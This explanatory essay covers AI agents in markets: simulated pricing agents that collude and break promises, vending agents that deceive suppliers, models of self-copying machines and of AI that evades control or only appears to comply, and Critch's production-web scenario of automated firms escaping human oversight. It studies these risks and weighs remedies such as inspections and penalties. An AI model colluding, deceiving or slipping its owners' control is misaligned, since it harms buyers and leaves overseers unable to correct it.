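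In half of those 12 trials, the agents elected one agent to hand out the puzzles. The winner gave itself more of the work, and in three cases agents traded votes for access. Zhang and Shang then ran four trials in which running out of energy had no consequences. Agents almost stopped giving gifts, but they still competed for control of the puzzles. They made 36 promises of access and kept nine. Only one trial had no puzzles, so the evidence that agents need productive work before they trade is weak. The other trials suggest that agents will bargain over whatever the rules make scarce, including political office.

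### From simulations to real markets

The finding most likely to hold in real markets is that telling AI agents to maximise profit can be enough to keep prices high. It has appeared in several models over more than two years, and an ordinary firm would give the same instruction. The size of the price rise is much less likely to hold, because the simulations fix the number of sellers. In a real market high margins attract new sellers, and Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that a few more can make a large difference to prices.

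How quickly newcomers arrive depends on the industry. If two AI-run firms overcharge for invoice software, a third can appear within weeks, but a competitor to the only two petrol stations in a valley needs land, tanks and a permit. The danger of collusion is therefore greatest where the same few sellers compete for years and newcomers struggle to enter, as on many airline routes. Keppo and colleagues report that Delta has announced it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares.

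Real sellers also differ from one another more than simulated ones do, which should make collusion harder. But much of that variety could disappear if firms rent the same pricing agent from one supplier and keep its default settings. An owner could also tell the agent not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions, but an owner who profits from high prices has little reason to give them.

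The simulations may be too optimistic in one respect. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents, unlike human managers, might be able to read each other's source code. Two sellers could run programs that charge the high price if the rival's code is identical and the competitive price otherwise. Neither could gain by switching to a program that undercuts, because the other's program would detect the change and charge the competitive price. The sellers could therefore keep prices high even if they competed only once and had no later chance to punish undercutting.

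### Agents that buy

Buyers can use agents too. Hadfield and Koh expect these agents to search more easily and have more information about what is for sale than people do, which could make sellers compete harder. Most people will not check 40 shops to save $2 on a kettle, but an agent could do it in seconds.

The market with the $1 product can show how much this helps. One number in its demand formula sets how different the two products seem to buyers, and so how readily they switch to the cheaper one. Suppose buyers' agents halve that number.

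| | Without buyers' agents | With buyers' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | $1.47 | $1.25 |
| Monopoly price | $1.92 | $1.86 |
| Gain from one round of undercutting | $7.40 | $15.40 |
| Loss from each round of price war | $11.50 | $24.50 |

Making buyers quicker to switch sellers would cut the markup by almost half if the sellers compete, but would save buyers only about 6 cents if they collude. The gain from undercutting doubles, but the loss from a price war also roughly doubles, so collusion still requires a δ of about 0.39. Quicker switching would therefore do little against sellers that already avoid competing.

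Buyers' agents could do more by bringing in sellers from further away. Buyers in a town with two office furniture suppliers might have 10 to choose from once agents compare delivered prices across the country. Buyers' agents could also negotiate in private, letting a seller offer a discount without its rival noticing and retaliating. Secrecy helps mainly where there are few sellers, since hiding the winning bids kept prices higher in Chiu and colleagues' freelance market.

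An agent that only gives advice could also push prices down. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI biases its recommendations to make a monopolist charge less. For example, it might advise against a $90 coat that the buyer values at $100, because a seller that expects this advice will lower the price to keep the sale. The buyer has to follow the advice even when the coat is worth buying, and the agent has to work for the buyer. An agent that a shop supplies for free may not. (Agents can also simply misjudge what their users want.)

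Better agents may also get better deals. Hadfield and Koh cite bargaining experiments by Zhu and colleagues that found large differences in the deals AI agents got, so people who can afford only a basic agent might pay more than others for the same car. Hadfield and Koh also warn of a race to choose tougher negotiators. If a buyer's agent refuses to pay more than $9,000 for a used car and the seller's refuses to accept less than $11,000, there is no sale, even if both people would have been happy with $10,000.

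Buyers' agents can collude as well. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, so competition should have pushed bids up to its full value. When told that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents often bid well below that value, and each made an average profit of about 11.5% of the item's value. When told instead that higher bids win more often, they made almost no profit. Low bids benefit the buyers at the expense of the seller, who may be a person. If two AI-run firms were the only employers in a town, their hiring agents might similarly learn not to outbid each other for staff.

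## Can prices keep AI-run firms producing for people?

Prices can keep AI-run firms producing for people if buyers can tell which machines and agents serve them. Competition alone may not be enough. In one economic model, machines spread if they put slightly too much of their output into copying themselves, even though every firm maximises profit and no sellers collude. In the model's only lasting state, people get nothing. But this result depends on strong assumptions, and ordinary measures such as random inspections could overturn it.

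### The first welfare theorem

Economists' main reason for trusting prices is the first welfare theorem, which Hadfield and Koh trace to Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu. It states that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The theorem has several conditions:

- Buyers and sellers take prices as given, because none of them is large enough to move prices.
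- Everybody would prefer to have more of something.
- Everything that affects people has a price, so a factory pays for the smoke it emits.
- Buyers know what they are buying, so goods of different quality can sell at different prices.

To prove this, suppose another arrangement made Ana better off and nobody worse off. Ana would already have bought her new basket of goods if she could have afforded it, so it must cost more than her income. Everybody else's new basket must cost at least as much as their income, or they could have bought something better. The new arrangement therefore costs more than everybody's income combined. But people's income includes all the firms' profits, so firms would have earned more by producing these goods, which is impossible because they were already maximising profit.

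The theorem does not protect people who have no income, since prices respond only to wants that people can pay for. The second welfare theorem partly addresses this. It states that a market can reach any efficient outcome if the government first redistributes what people own.

Collusion breaks the first condition, and pricing agents have colluded in many experiments. In a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes, the first condition holds but the last does not, because firms buy machines without knowing exactly what the software will do.

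### Machines that copy themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy with machines, a fixed supply of electricity and a single consumption good. Each firm runs one machine, which lasts one period. The firm decides how much electricity the machine gets, and the machine's software determines what the machine makes with it. Software of type *h* first makes *h* new machines, then uses any remaining capacity to make the consumption good.

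Every new machine inherits the software of the machine that built it, so *h* is passed on like a gene. A machine with *h* = 1 builds just enough to replace itself. A small copying error could produce one with *h* = 1.1, which makes more machines and fewer goods for people. In an AI-run firm, *h* might represent how much of the firm's output the managing agent uses to run more copies of itself.

Here is an illustration with numbers that are not from Ely and Szentes. Suppose a machine that gets *e* units of electricity produces

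f(e) = 4e ÷ (1 + e)

and the whole economy has one unit of electricity, which the machines share equally. (Ely and Szentes assume the Inada conditions, under which the first sliver of an input is infinitely productive. This simpler formula does without them.)

| Machines | Total output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
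| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

People are best off when there is one machine. In that equilibrium, a machine, a unit of electricity and a unit of the consumption good can each have a price of 1. The firm pays 2 for its machine and electricity, sells one new machine and one unit of the consumption good for a total of 2, and breaks even.

With three machines, each gets a third of a unit of electricity, just enough for it to replace itself. Machines and electricity both have a price of zero, because the firms have nothing to sell to people. This can also be an equilibrium when buyers cannot identify the software. It resembles an extreme form of what Andrew Critch calls a production web, a network of automated companies that supply one another and need no input from outside.

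Ely and Szentes ask which equilibria are evolutionarily stable, meaning they would survive if a few machines with different software appeared. Whether an equilibrium is stable depends on what buyers can see.

### If buyers can identify the software

Suppose a machine with altered software uses a full unit of electricity to produce 1.1 copies of itself and 0.9 units of the consumption good. If buyers recognise the software and the copies sell for nothing, the firm earns 0.9 from the consumption good and pays 1 for electricity. The firm does better to leave the machine unplugged, so the altered software dies out.

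This is the idea behind Theorem 1, which states that stable, efficient equilibria exist when buyers can identify every machine's software. It does not state that every efficient equilibrium is stable. In the example, if the altered machine's copies sold for 1 like any others, the firm would earn 0.9 + 1.1 = 2, cover its costs and keep the machine running. An owner would leave the machine unplugged only if its copies sold for less than about 0.09.

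Such a low price makes sense if buyers look far enough ahead. Neither the altered machine nor any of its descendants ever produces enough consumption goods to cover the cost of its own electricity, so anybody who pays a normal price for one is relying on selling its copies to somebody else.

### If all machines look alike

If buyers cannot tell machines apart, all machines have the same price and get the same electricity. The number of altered machines then grows by 10% a period. If they start as one machine in a million, they reach one in a hundred after about 97 periods.

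Firms have little reason to look for altered machines. If machines sell for 1, the owner of an altered machine loses 0.1 in consumption goods and gains 0.1 in machines, so its profit is the same. Human owners can unplug the machines in this model, which Ely and Szentes consider the "best case scenario for humans", but no owner has a motive to do so.

The efficient equilibrium is therefore unstable, but the state with three machines is stable because each has only enough electricity to produce one unit of output, and no software can turn that into more than one copy. By Theorem 2, this kind of state, where people consume nothing, is the only stable equilibrium when buyers know nothing about the software.

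### If buyers see an imperfect record

Ely and Szentes consider it most realistic that buyers have partial information about a machine. Before buying one, they see a record of how many copies the machine that built it made, with a random error of at most *a* in either direction. A normal machine's record is therefore always between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*. All machines are normal in equilibrium, so buyers pay the same price for any machine whose record is in that range.

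An altered machine stands out only if its record is above 1 + *a*. Ely and Szentes make the assumption least favourable to it, that firms destroy all its copies whenever this happens. Each period, the number of altered machines then grows by a factor of at least

h × (probability that the record is no higher than 1 + a)

Suppose *a* is 0.1 and the errors have a triangular distribution, in which small errors are most common and the probability falls steadily to zero at 0.1 in either direction.

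| Copies per machine | Chance of a normal-looking record | Guaranteed growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 99.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.02 | 98% | 0.9996 |
| 1.05 | 87.5% | 0.92 |
| 1.10 | 50% | 0.55 |

Machines that make 1.1 copies of themselves could die out because firms would often catch them, but those that make 1.01 copies would still grow in number by at least 0.5% a period. Halving the excess from 0.02 to 0.01 copies halves the reproductive advantage but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter, from 2% to 0.5%. So however precise the records are, a small enough alteration can still spread.

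According to Theorem 3, unless buyers can identify software perfectly, the only stable equilibrium is one in which people consume nothing. Hadfield and Koh called this a "stark failure of the first welfare theorem" in the September 2025 draft of their survey, but they removed their discussion of the model from the December version.

### How long it would take

The theorem gives no time scale. With triangular errors, the fastest growth that the proof guarantees is about *a*²/2 per period, so doubling the precision of the records cuts the guaranteed rate of spread to a quarter.

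| Largest error in the records | Guaranteed growth per period | Periods to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | about 140 |
| 0.05 | 0.12% | about 560 |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | about 13,900 |

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) estimate that training and deploying an AI takes between three months and a year. If each period lasts that long, altered machines would double in 35 to 140 years with the least precise records and in about 3,500 years or more with the most precise. They could spread faster if firms kept some machines with suspicious records. Periods could also be much shorter, because copying finished software takes far less time than training it, although the copies need new chips to run on.

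The guarantee also depends on how errors are distributed. The proof requires the probability density of errors to fall to zero at the edge of their range, so that the largest errors are very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 are equally likely, a machine that makes 1.01 copies has a suspicious record 5% of the time. If firms destroy its copies whenever this happens, its numbers shrink to 1.01 × 0.95 ≈ 0.96 of what they were. With uniform errors, the proof fails whenever the largest error is below 0.5.

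Larger measurement errors probably become gradually rarer in practice rather than stopping abruptly at a limit, so Ely and Szentes's choice is the more realistic one. Their buyers are less realistic, because they treat every record within the normal range alike. With triangular errors, a record of 1.095 is 11 times as likely to come from a machine that makes 1.05 copies as from a normal one. If a tenth of all machines were altered in this way, a buyer who saw that record should conclude that the machine was probably altered. Prices could therefore start to respond as altered machines became common. Stability analysis leaves this out because it tests only whether a tiny number of altered machines would begin to spread.

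### Inspections, recalls and human-run competitors

The model has no regulator, but suppose one inspected a random 1 in 200 machines each period, correctly identified their software, and scrapped any altered machines along with their copies. In the triangular example, no altered machine would then be guaranteed to spread. If firms also destroyed every machine with a suspicious record, as in the worst case above, even the fastest-growing type would slowly die out, which extensive but imprecise monitoring could not achieve without the inspections.

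Recalls could do even more, because copies share the same code. After an inspector finds one altered machine, its owner could search for every other machine with that code. A manufacturer can catch copying errors without understanding the software by checking that each new copy is identical to an approved original, as companies already do with software updates. But this check would not show whether an approved new version has a hidden tendency to expand itself.

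The decline might also be easy to see if firms could throw surplus machines away, because in the example it would then be gradual. Ely and Szentes assume that firms cannot do this, though they note that free disposal would leave the analysis "qualitatively the same". If software that makes *h* copies had spread everywhere and firms scrapped the machines they did not need, people would consume (2 − √h)².

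| Copies per machine | Consumption | Share of new machines scrapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 0.90 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 67% |

Consumption reaches zero at four copies. Long before that, national statistics would show firms scrapping half of all new machines, even if nobody could tell which machines were at fault.

Competition from human-run firms could also restore production for people. If machines made only machines but one firm still had equipment whose output people could direct, that firm could buy electricity for almost nothing and sell consumption goods to people who had none. Its rivals could not outbid it for electricity because they would have no revenue from sales to people. The bad equilibrium therefore lasts only if nobody can run a machine without its software. Ely and Szentes assume this, since people in their model cannot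 modify the software. An economy that kept some human-directed production, or the ability to restart it, could escape that equilibrium.

### Rewards for serving people

Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an earlier draft, proposes other changes to the model, including letting the cost of production rise with scale, which would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. This might not help much, because the fixed electricity supply already limits the number of machines, and a cost increase that applied equally to all of them would not stop altered machines from increasing their share. It would help if the cost rose specifically for machines that make extra copies.

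The post also suggests richer contracts between people and machines, so that people could do more than destroy the altered machines they detect. Ely and Szentes's machines have no preferences, so they could not respond to a contract, but their sellers could. For example, a manufacturer might leave a deposit that it loses if its machines make too many copies.

Lo and Zhao show how large a reward would have to be in a different model. Each running copy of an AI either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on serving people or spends everything on its own reproduction. People try to reward the helpful copies and judge each copy correctly with probability *s*. If the reward is a fraction *B* of a copy's normal reproduction, selection favours lineages that always serve people when

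(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

If serving people takes 10% of a copy's resources, the reward must be 12.5% when people's accuracy is 90%, and 50% when their accuracy is 60%. If their accuracy is 50%, they are only guessing, and no reward is large enough.

This is more hopeful than Theorem 3 because people do not need perfect information. A lineage that serves people slightly less often loses rewards in proportion, while in Ely and Szentes's model a slight alteration almost never shows up in the records. Which of these is closer to real AI-run firms is an empirical question. A firm that fails to deliver 1 order in 100 will get complaints about that order, but one that spends 1% too much on computing may never have an unhappy customer.

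Lo and Zhao also consider the case where people give AI systems no regular rewards and only help restore them after a large failure, favouring those that were helpful. If such failures happen in 2% of cycles and serving people costs 10%, selection favours serving people at most 20% of the time. Reaching even 20% requires that people always judge correctly which systems were helpful, and that AI systems cannot restore themselves. If the accuracy of these judgements falls below about 86%, selection favours no service at all.

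A person who pays to check AI systems helps everyone, including people who do not pay, so checking tends to disappear in Lo and Zhao's model unless those who do it get some private benefit. Firms that inspect machines in a market would face the same free-rider problem, which a tax-funded inspector could avoid. Lo and Zhao also find that strong penalties combined with imperfect evaluation can favour AI that evades control or only appears to comply, so harsher punishment is not a simple substitute for better checks.

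### When successors differ from their makers

Ely and Szentes assume that every copy inherits an altered trait, and very small alterations depend heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead that 1 in every 100 copies lost the trait. A machine that makes 1.01 copies on average would leave 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999 copies that still had it, so the trait would slowly disappear unless new errors kept creating it. An alteration large enough to survive these losses would be easier to detect.

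Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, drops the assumption of perfect inheritance. Each AI designs successors that may be very different from itself, and people decide how much computing power each successor gets. An AI's fitness is its share of that computing power. Fitness need not rise over time, since a line of AIs could keep designing worse successors. But Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest level the AIs can reach if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line that stays just like itself. He calls the second condition "locking". Ely and Szentes's machines meet it in an extreme form because they always copy themselves.

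High fitness is good for people only if they give computing power to the right systems. Suppose evaluators score one AI at 8 because it is useful, and another at 10 because it is slightly less useful, at 7, but gains 3 points by misleading them. The second gets more computing power. Harris shows that if deception adds to fitness in this way, evolution selects for both usefulness and deception. He suggests basing the allocation on objective performance at a well-defined task instead of human judgement. Profit might seem like an objective measure, but a firm can also raise its profit by misleading people, as the simulated vending agents did when they deceived their suppliers. (Harris's AIs do not communicate or adapt to one another, so his model leaves out some of the ways they could deceive.)

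The broader disagreement is over whether competition or people's preferences will determine which AI spreads. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition pushes people to choose competitive AI over safe AI. *The Selfish Machine* replies that people can select for traits they like, such as docility, so even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish AI. It agrees that AI reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. In Ely and Szentes's model, people select machines by deciding how much electricity each one gets, but they can't see the trait that matters. So human control over which AI spreads is of little use unless somebody can also check what the AI does.

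### Agents that buy for people

Prices can also become less reliable when AI agents shop for people. Hadfield and Koh point out that people can't fully describe what they want to such an agent, so its purchases will differ from the ones they would have chosen. People then get goods that suit them less well, even if prices stay the same. The agents' mistakes can also change prices, which misleads producers about what people want.

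Hadfield and Koh explain that the second distortion disappears if markets are large and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Suppose a million households each want one bag of coffee a week, but each agent orders either none or two at random. Total orders will typically be within about 1,000 bags, or 0.1%, of the right number, so the price barely changes and coffee roasters produce about the right amount, even though about half the households get no coffee. In a village of 10 households, the typical error would be about three bags, enough to mislead the local shop.

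Errors do not cancel out if the agents share them. If all million agents ran on one model that overestimated how much coffee people wanted by 10%, they would order 100,000 extra bags every week. The price would rise, and roasters would expand to produce coffee that nobody wanted. Hadfield and Koh mention other possible causes of such errors, including agents that favour certain marketplaces and third parties that manipulate agents' choices. When agents share errors like these, a market with a million buyers may contain only a few independent judgements.

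Mistakes by buyers' agents do not always harm buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which distorted choices lower market prices, and consumers can gain more from the lower prices than they lose from unsuitable purchases.

Searching more options does not necessarily make up for misunderstanding what people want. In a model by Liang, which Hadfield and Koh also describe, AI "clones" search an unlimited number of candidates for matches on people's behalf. When a good match depends on many characteristics, even small errors in how the clones represent people add up, and a person does better by meeting two candidates herself. If comfort, colour and size all matter to someone buying a sofa, and an AI agent is slightly wrong about each preference, the agent may choose worse from 10,000 sofas than the buyer would in a shop with two.

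People can correct some of these errors by returning goods. They will notice a sofa that does not fit through the door, but they may not notice that their agent always picks the slightly more expensive of two similar coffees. If a million agents do this, the sales figures will look like a real preference for that coffee, and an AI-run roaster that follows them will make more of it.

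## Could AI-run firms come to do without people?

AI-run firms could do without people if they could get everything they need from one another and if their owners could no longer make them pay out or shut down. No firm comes close to the first condition today. Mona's café needs baristas, and Skyfall AI's plan for Steve left banking and taxes to people. It is harder to explain how the second condition could come about, because owners have good reason to keep control of firms that make them money. Researchers disagree mainly about whether competition could push owners to give up control gradually.

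### The production web

The best-known scenario comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In its main version, events run as follows:

1. Technology companies sell software that reads a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their job, including settling disputes between staff.
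2. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so the software spreads through almost every industry. In some firms it replaces the chief executive.
3. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, so they increasingly deal with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing can soon supply one another with everything they need. One of them automates engineering too, and within a few years nearly all the workers have left with generous retirement packages.
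4. Human-run banks are too slow for these firms, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the payment records that would have helped them follow what the firms do.
5. Board members can no longer tell whether their firms serve people or merely keep them content. Courts offer little help, because competition law looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods.
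6. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the firms and cannot stop them. The firms no longer need to please anybody. They gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people cannot survive.

Nobody in this scenario sets out to harm people. Each firm roughly tries to maximise production in its industry, but its real goals are encoded in a large network of parameters that nobody can read. People would also get little warning from their living standards, because they lose the ability to monitor the firms while goods are still getting cheaper, and they lose their share of output last.

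### Companies that need no customers

Critch credits an earlier version of the idea to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, who called it an "ascended economy". *Ascended Economy?* (Alexander, 2016) starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software. An automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated firms. Each staff change makes commercial sense, but by the end no person wants anything the company does.

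In Alexander's smallest example of such an economy, one firm turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and the two trade with each other forever. Whether firms like these could keep going depends on their yields. If a robot takes a tonne of steel to build and produces 1.5 tonnes before it wears out, the pair can grow by half with every generation of robots. If it produces only 0.9 tonnes, the pair shrinks by a tenth each generation unless somebody outside supplies more steel. The same goes for every other input. Firms that made everything except the chips in their robots would have to stop if they could no longer get chips, so whoever controlled the chip supply could still control the firms.

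Alexander doubts that anybody would create such a loop on purpose. The first companies sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every chain of customers should lead back to a person, and so should every chain of shareholders. But he can imagine a loop forming by accident, and mentions two pricing programs that unintentionally drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million.

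Alexander also worries about small errors in long chains of firms. If 100 layers of firms separate a mine from any human customer, each layer may want something slightly different from what the next one needs. He gives no numbers, but if each layer kept 99% of the original purpose and the losses compounded, 37% would be left at the end. If each kept 95%, less than 1% would be left. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way. Customers normally do, as when a lorry maker sends back the wrong batteries, so the danger is greatest for errors that no customer notices or minds.

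### Why the order of events might not matter

Critch describes several versions of the production web. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, some banks automate and keep the AI-run firms as customers, and regulators demand detailed reports on how the firms' spending benefits society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, and governments eventually find that they could shut the firms down only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them.

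The fastest version of Critch's scenario takes about two years. A company releases free software for automated bargaining, and developers use it to build organisations that broker deals by email for a cut of the profits. By day 150 these organisations have arrangements with almost every major company. Some run anonymous news sites that leak true information when it helps them, and one builds free houses, which makes the public grateful. Later they build factories that build more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five others a day until its materials run out. With unlimited materials, one factory would become about 60 million in 10 days. Real factories would run short of metal and power long before that. Critch takes no position on how fast such an economy could develop.

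All the versions end the same way because the same competitive pressure drives them. Critch calls this pressure a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when somebody interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic because it does not depend on who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If a friend distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It also makes little difference who walks in front. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to skip the restaurant than to persuade one person.

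This would mean that closing or repairing one AI-run firm achieves little, because a competitor takes over its role. Critch wants people both to make each AI system strongly opposed to pushing humans aside and to reduce the competitive pressure on all firms at once. He adds that some of these processes are good. Competition between private regulators to find the best safety rules might be one.

The different versions illustrate the idea but are weak evidence for it, because Critch chose each ending. One commenter objected that the scenarios assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change, whereas big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can object. Another pointed out that the slow versions need people to keep failing to coordinate for years, despite many chances to stop the process, which would take strong as well as persistent pressure.

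*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the scenario with a larger role for shareholders. Firms automate one department at a time, and shareholders revolt when a company's quarterly returns lag behind those of fully automated competitors. Shareholders might therefore replace a board that wanted to keep people in charge. This makes the pressure to automate more believable but the ending more puzzling, because these same shareholders end up with nothing in the scenario.

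### Why would firms stop paying their owners?

In the comments under Critch's post, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why any company would aim to maximise production if its AI served its shareholders. He argued that a company with such an AI would automate as fully as any other, trade in the same network and produce as efficiently. In his view, competition explains why firms invest most of what they earn, but it does not determine who enjoys the proceeds.

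Suppose that two automated steel firms both reinvest all their profits for 20 years. In year 21, the owners of each firm ask for the profits for the first time. One firm's AI pays its owners, who spend the money on houses and holidays, while the other firm's AI builds more steelworks instead. Competition could not have favoured either firm during the first 20 years, because they behaved identically.

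Christiano also wondered why an AI chief executive that served its board would not explain to the board where things were heading. If food and water ran short, he added, firms that served their owners should work as hard at producing food as they had at producing steel.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, the AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Although the AI follows its instructions at each step, the company's actions gradually move further from what its owners want.

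The owner of a firm run by Steve could start to reduce human approval without much thought. The policy engine might hold refunds above $30 for approval. If a competitor's agent pays refunds of up to $300 immediately and wins customers, the owner raises the limit, and the next year raises the limit for supplier contracts too.

Critch warned against treating an almost perfectly aligned system as if it were perfect, because small faults multiply. His example was 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times, which is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, or practically zero. The example fits a firm whose mistakes build on one another, as when each generation of software designs the next, but it fits less well where mistakes are separate. An agent that gets one purchase in 10,000 wrong makes about 100 bad purchases in a million, which its owner can easily tolerate.

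Christiano did not accept that such a chief executive was nearly aligned. He saw it as a standard example of misalignment when an agent keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants, or when it will not return the owner's property when asked. He would solve the problem by building better agents.

Another commenter suggested that the two disagreed about how much work a check-in takes. An AI that needs check-ins is only slightly misaligned if a small team can do each one in a couple of days, but the problem is much more serious if each one takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system.

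Random checks could greatly reduce that cost. Suppose a firm's agents make 1,000 important decisions a day and a person needs five minutes to review each. Reviewing them all would take 83 hours a day, but reviewing 10 at random would take 50 minutes. If one decision in 100 went against the board's wishes, reviewers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one within a month. But random checks work only if reviewers can recognise a bad decision, and they would probably miss a single decision that gave away the whole company.

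### The boards' choice as a game

Critch's argument about check-ins is easier to assess as a game between two boards. Suppose each board gets 3 if both keep their check-ins. If only one board drops them, its faster company takes customers from the other, and it gets 4 while the other gets 1. If both drop them, neither gains customers and both have less control over their companies, so each gets 2. The first board's results are then:

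| | Second board keeps check-ins | Second board drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| First board keeps check-ins | 3 | 1 |
| First board drops check-ins | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the second board does, the first gains 1 by dropping its check-ins. The second board faces the same choice, so both drop them and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both kept them. Economists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma.

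A penalty of 2 for dropping check-ins reverses the result, making it better for each board to keep them whatever the other does. If the other board keeps them, a board that drops them now gets 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 it gets by keeping them. If the other board drops them, it gets 2 − 2 = 0 by dropping them too, less than the 1 it gets by keeping them. Both boards therefore keep check-ins, and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if offenders were always caught. If inspectors caught only one in four, the penalty would have to be above 4.

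The boards might also keep their check-ins without a penalty if they face the same choice every quarter. The formula for sellers who keep prices high applies here too. If each board would respond to a breach by dropping its own check-ins for good, both do best to keep them whenever a point next quarter is worth at least (4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 2) = 0.5 points today. Most boards value the future more than that. But a board cannot easily see whether a competitor still reviews its AI's decisions, whereas sellers can see each other's prices. Agreements would also get harder with more companies, just as adding sellers made it harder for pricing agents to keep prices up. Competition law, which Critch mentions as a reason why boards fail to strike a bargain, could be another obstacle.

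In this game, boards regret dropping check-ins only if unsupervised agents serve them worse. If the agents did exactly what their owners wanted, two boards that dropped check-ins might get 4 each, and there would be no dilemma. Misaligned agents would do less damage if every board kept watching them. The scenario therefore requires both a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination. The AI researcher Rohin Shah made this point in his summary of the exchange, and Critch agreed. Critch and Christiano still differ over which failure is easier to prevent.

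*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds a similar race in a formal model of automation. Each firm expects to take market share from its rivals by automating more than they do, but when all of them automate equally, the gains cancel out. If two firms split a market evenly and each automates in the hope of reaching 60%, each still ends up with half. As AI produces more per task compared with a person, firms in the model automate more, but the best level of automation for all of them together stays the same, so better AI makes the excess larger. The model is about jobs and demand, not control over AI, and it understates the benefit of lower prices, which let people buy more with each dollar. Still, it supports the idea that better technology can make this kind of race worse.

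The payoffs could also change as the game goes on. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people losing control through many small decisions that each save time or money. They eventually lose the skills they would need to take back control, and essential services come to depend on the AI so heavily that switching it off, like switching off a country's power grid, would do enormous harm. A penalty for dropping check-ins would therefore do more good early, while boards still have people who can review the AI's decisions.

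### What it costs to keep serving people

Christiano also argued that even if firms that ignore people grow faster, the difference may be too small to matter for a very long time. He relied on an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman, who considered an extreme case in which two civilisations spread through space from neighbouring stars. One wants to fill the universe with happy lives, and the other only wants to expand.

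The first civilisation can expand almost as fast as its rival, even though happy lives use up resources, because it can wait to create them until it has reached the most distant galaxies within range. Until then, each probe only has to carry the instruction to create them, which takes up a tiny part of its memory. Shulman supposed that this slows the probes by one part in a trillion, so they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year over 10 billion light years. He also expected error-correcting codes to protect the instruction from copying mistakes, which distinguishes his probes from the self-copying machines in Ely and Szentes's model.

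In an economy, the corresponding cost is the money that people spend instead of reinvesting. Suppose people own a small part of the economy and reinvest a fraction *s* of their income, while everybody else reinvests a larger fraction *S* and earns the same return. Once the economy has grown by a factor of *G*, people's share of it has changed by a factor of

G^(s/S − 1)

In Christiano's example, most owners reinvest 99% and one person reinvests 95% while the economy grows 10,000-fold. He estimated that this person's share would fall by about half, but the formula gives a smaller loss of 31%. The table also shows results for people who spend more.

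| Fraction reinvested | Share left after 10,000-fold growth | Wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% of the original share | 6,900 times |
| 80% | 17% | 1,700 times |
| 50% | 1% | 105 times |

At 3% growth a year, the economy would take about 310 years to grow that much. By then, people who spent half their income would be about 100 times as rich as before, but they would have lost nearly all their influence over the economy.

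People would probably not keep spending half their income, however. A family that spends $50,000 of a $100,000 income would reinvest 95% of a $1 million income if its spending stayed the same. The cost of feeding and housing people stays roughly fixed while the economy grows, so it becomes a shrinking share of the total. This is the strongest reason to think that a firm or country need not be ruined by looking after people. Christiano added that taxes usually move far more from people who save a lot to people who save little.

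The argument does not apply to people who own nothing. Even owners could end up worse off if machines bid up the price of land and energy, as in Korinek's model, faster than the owners' wealth grew.

### The early disadvantage

Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny. He thought the danger lay earlier, when competitors are closely matched and a small lead could decide who sets the rules. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares mainly about efficient business grows up within A, and its fully automated companies make A more productive than B. By the time A's leaders notice, they have little power over the group, and B feels so threatened that it lets a similar group grow. No single step is alarming enough for the leaders of A and B to meet and stop it.

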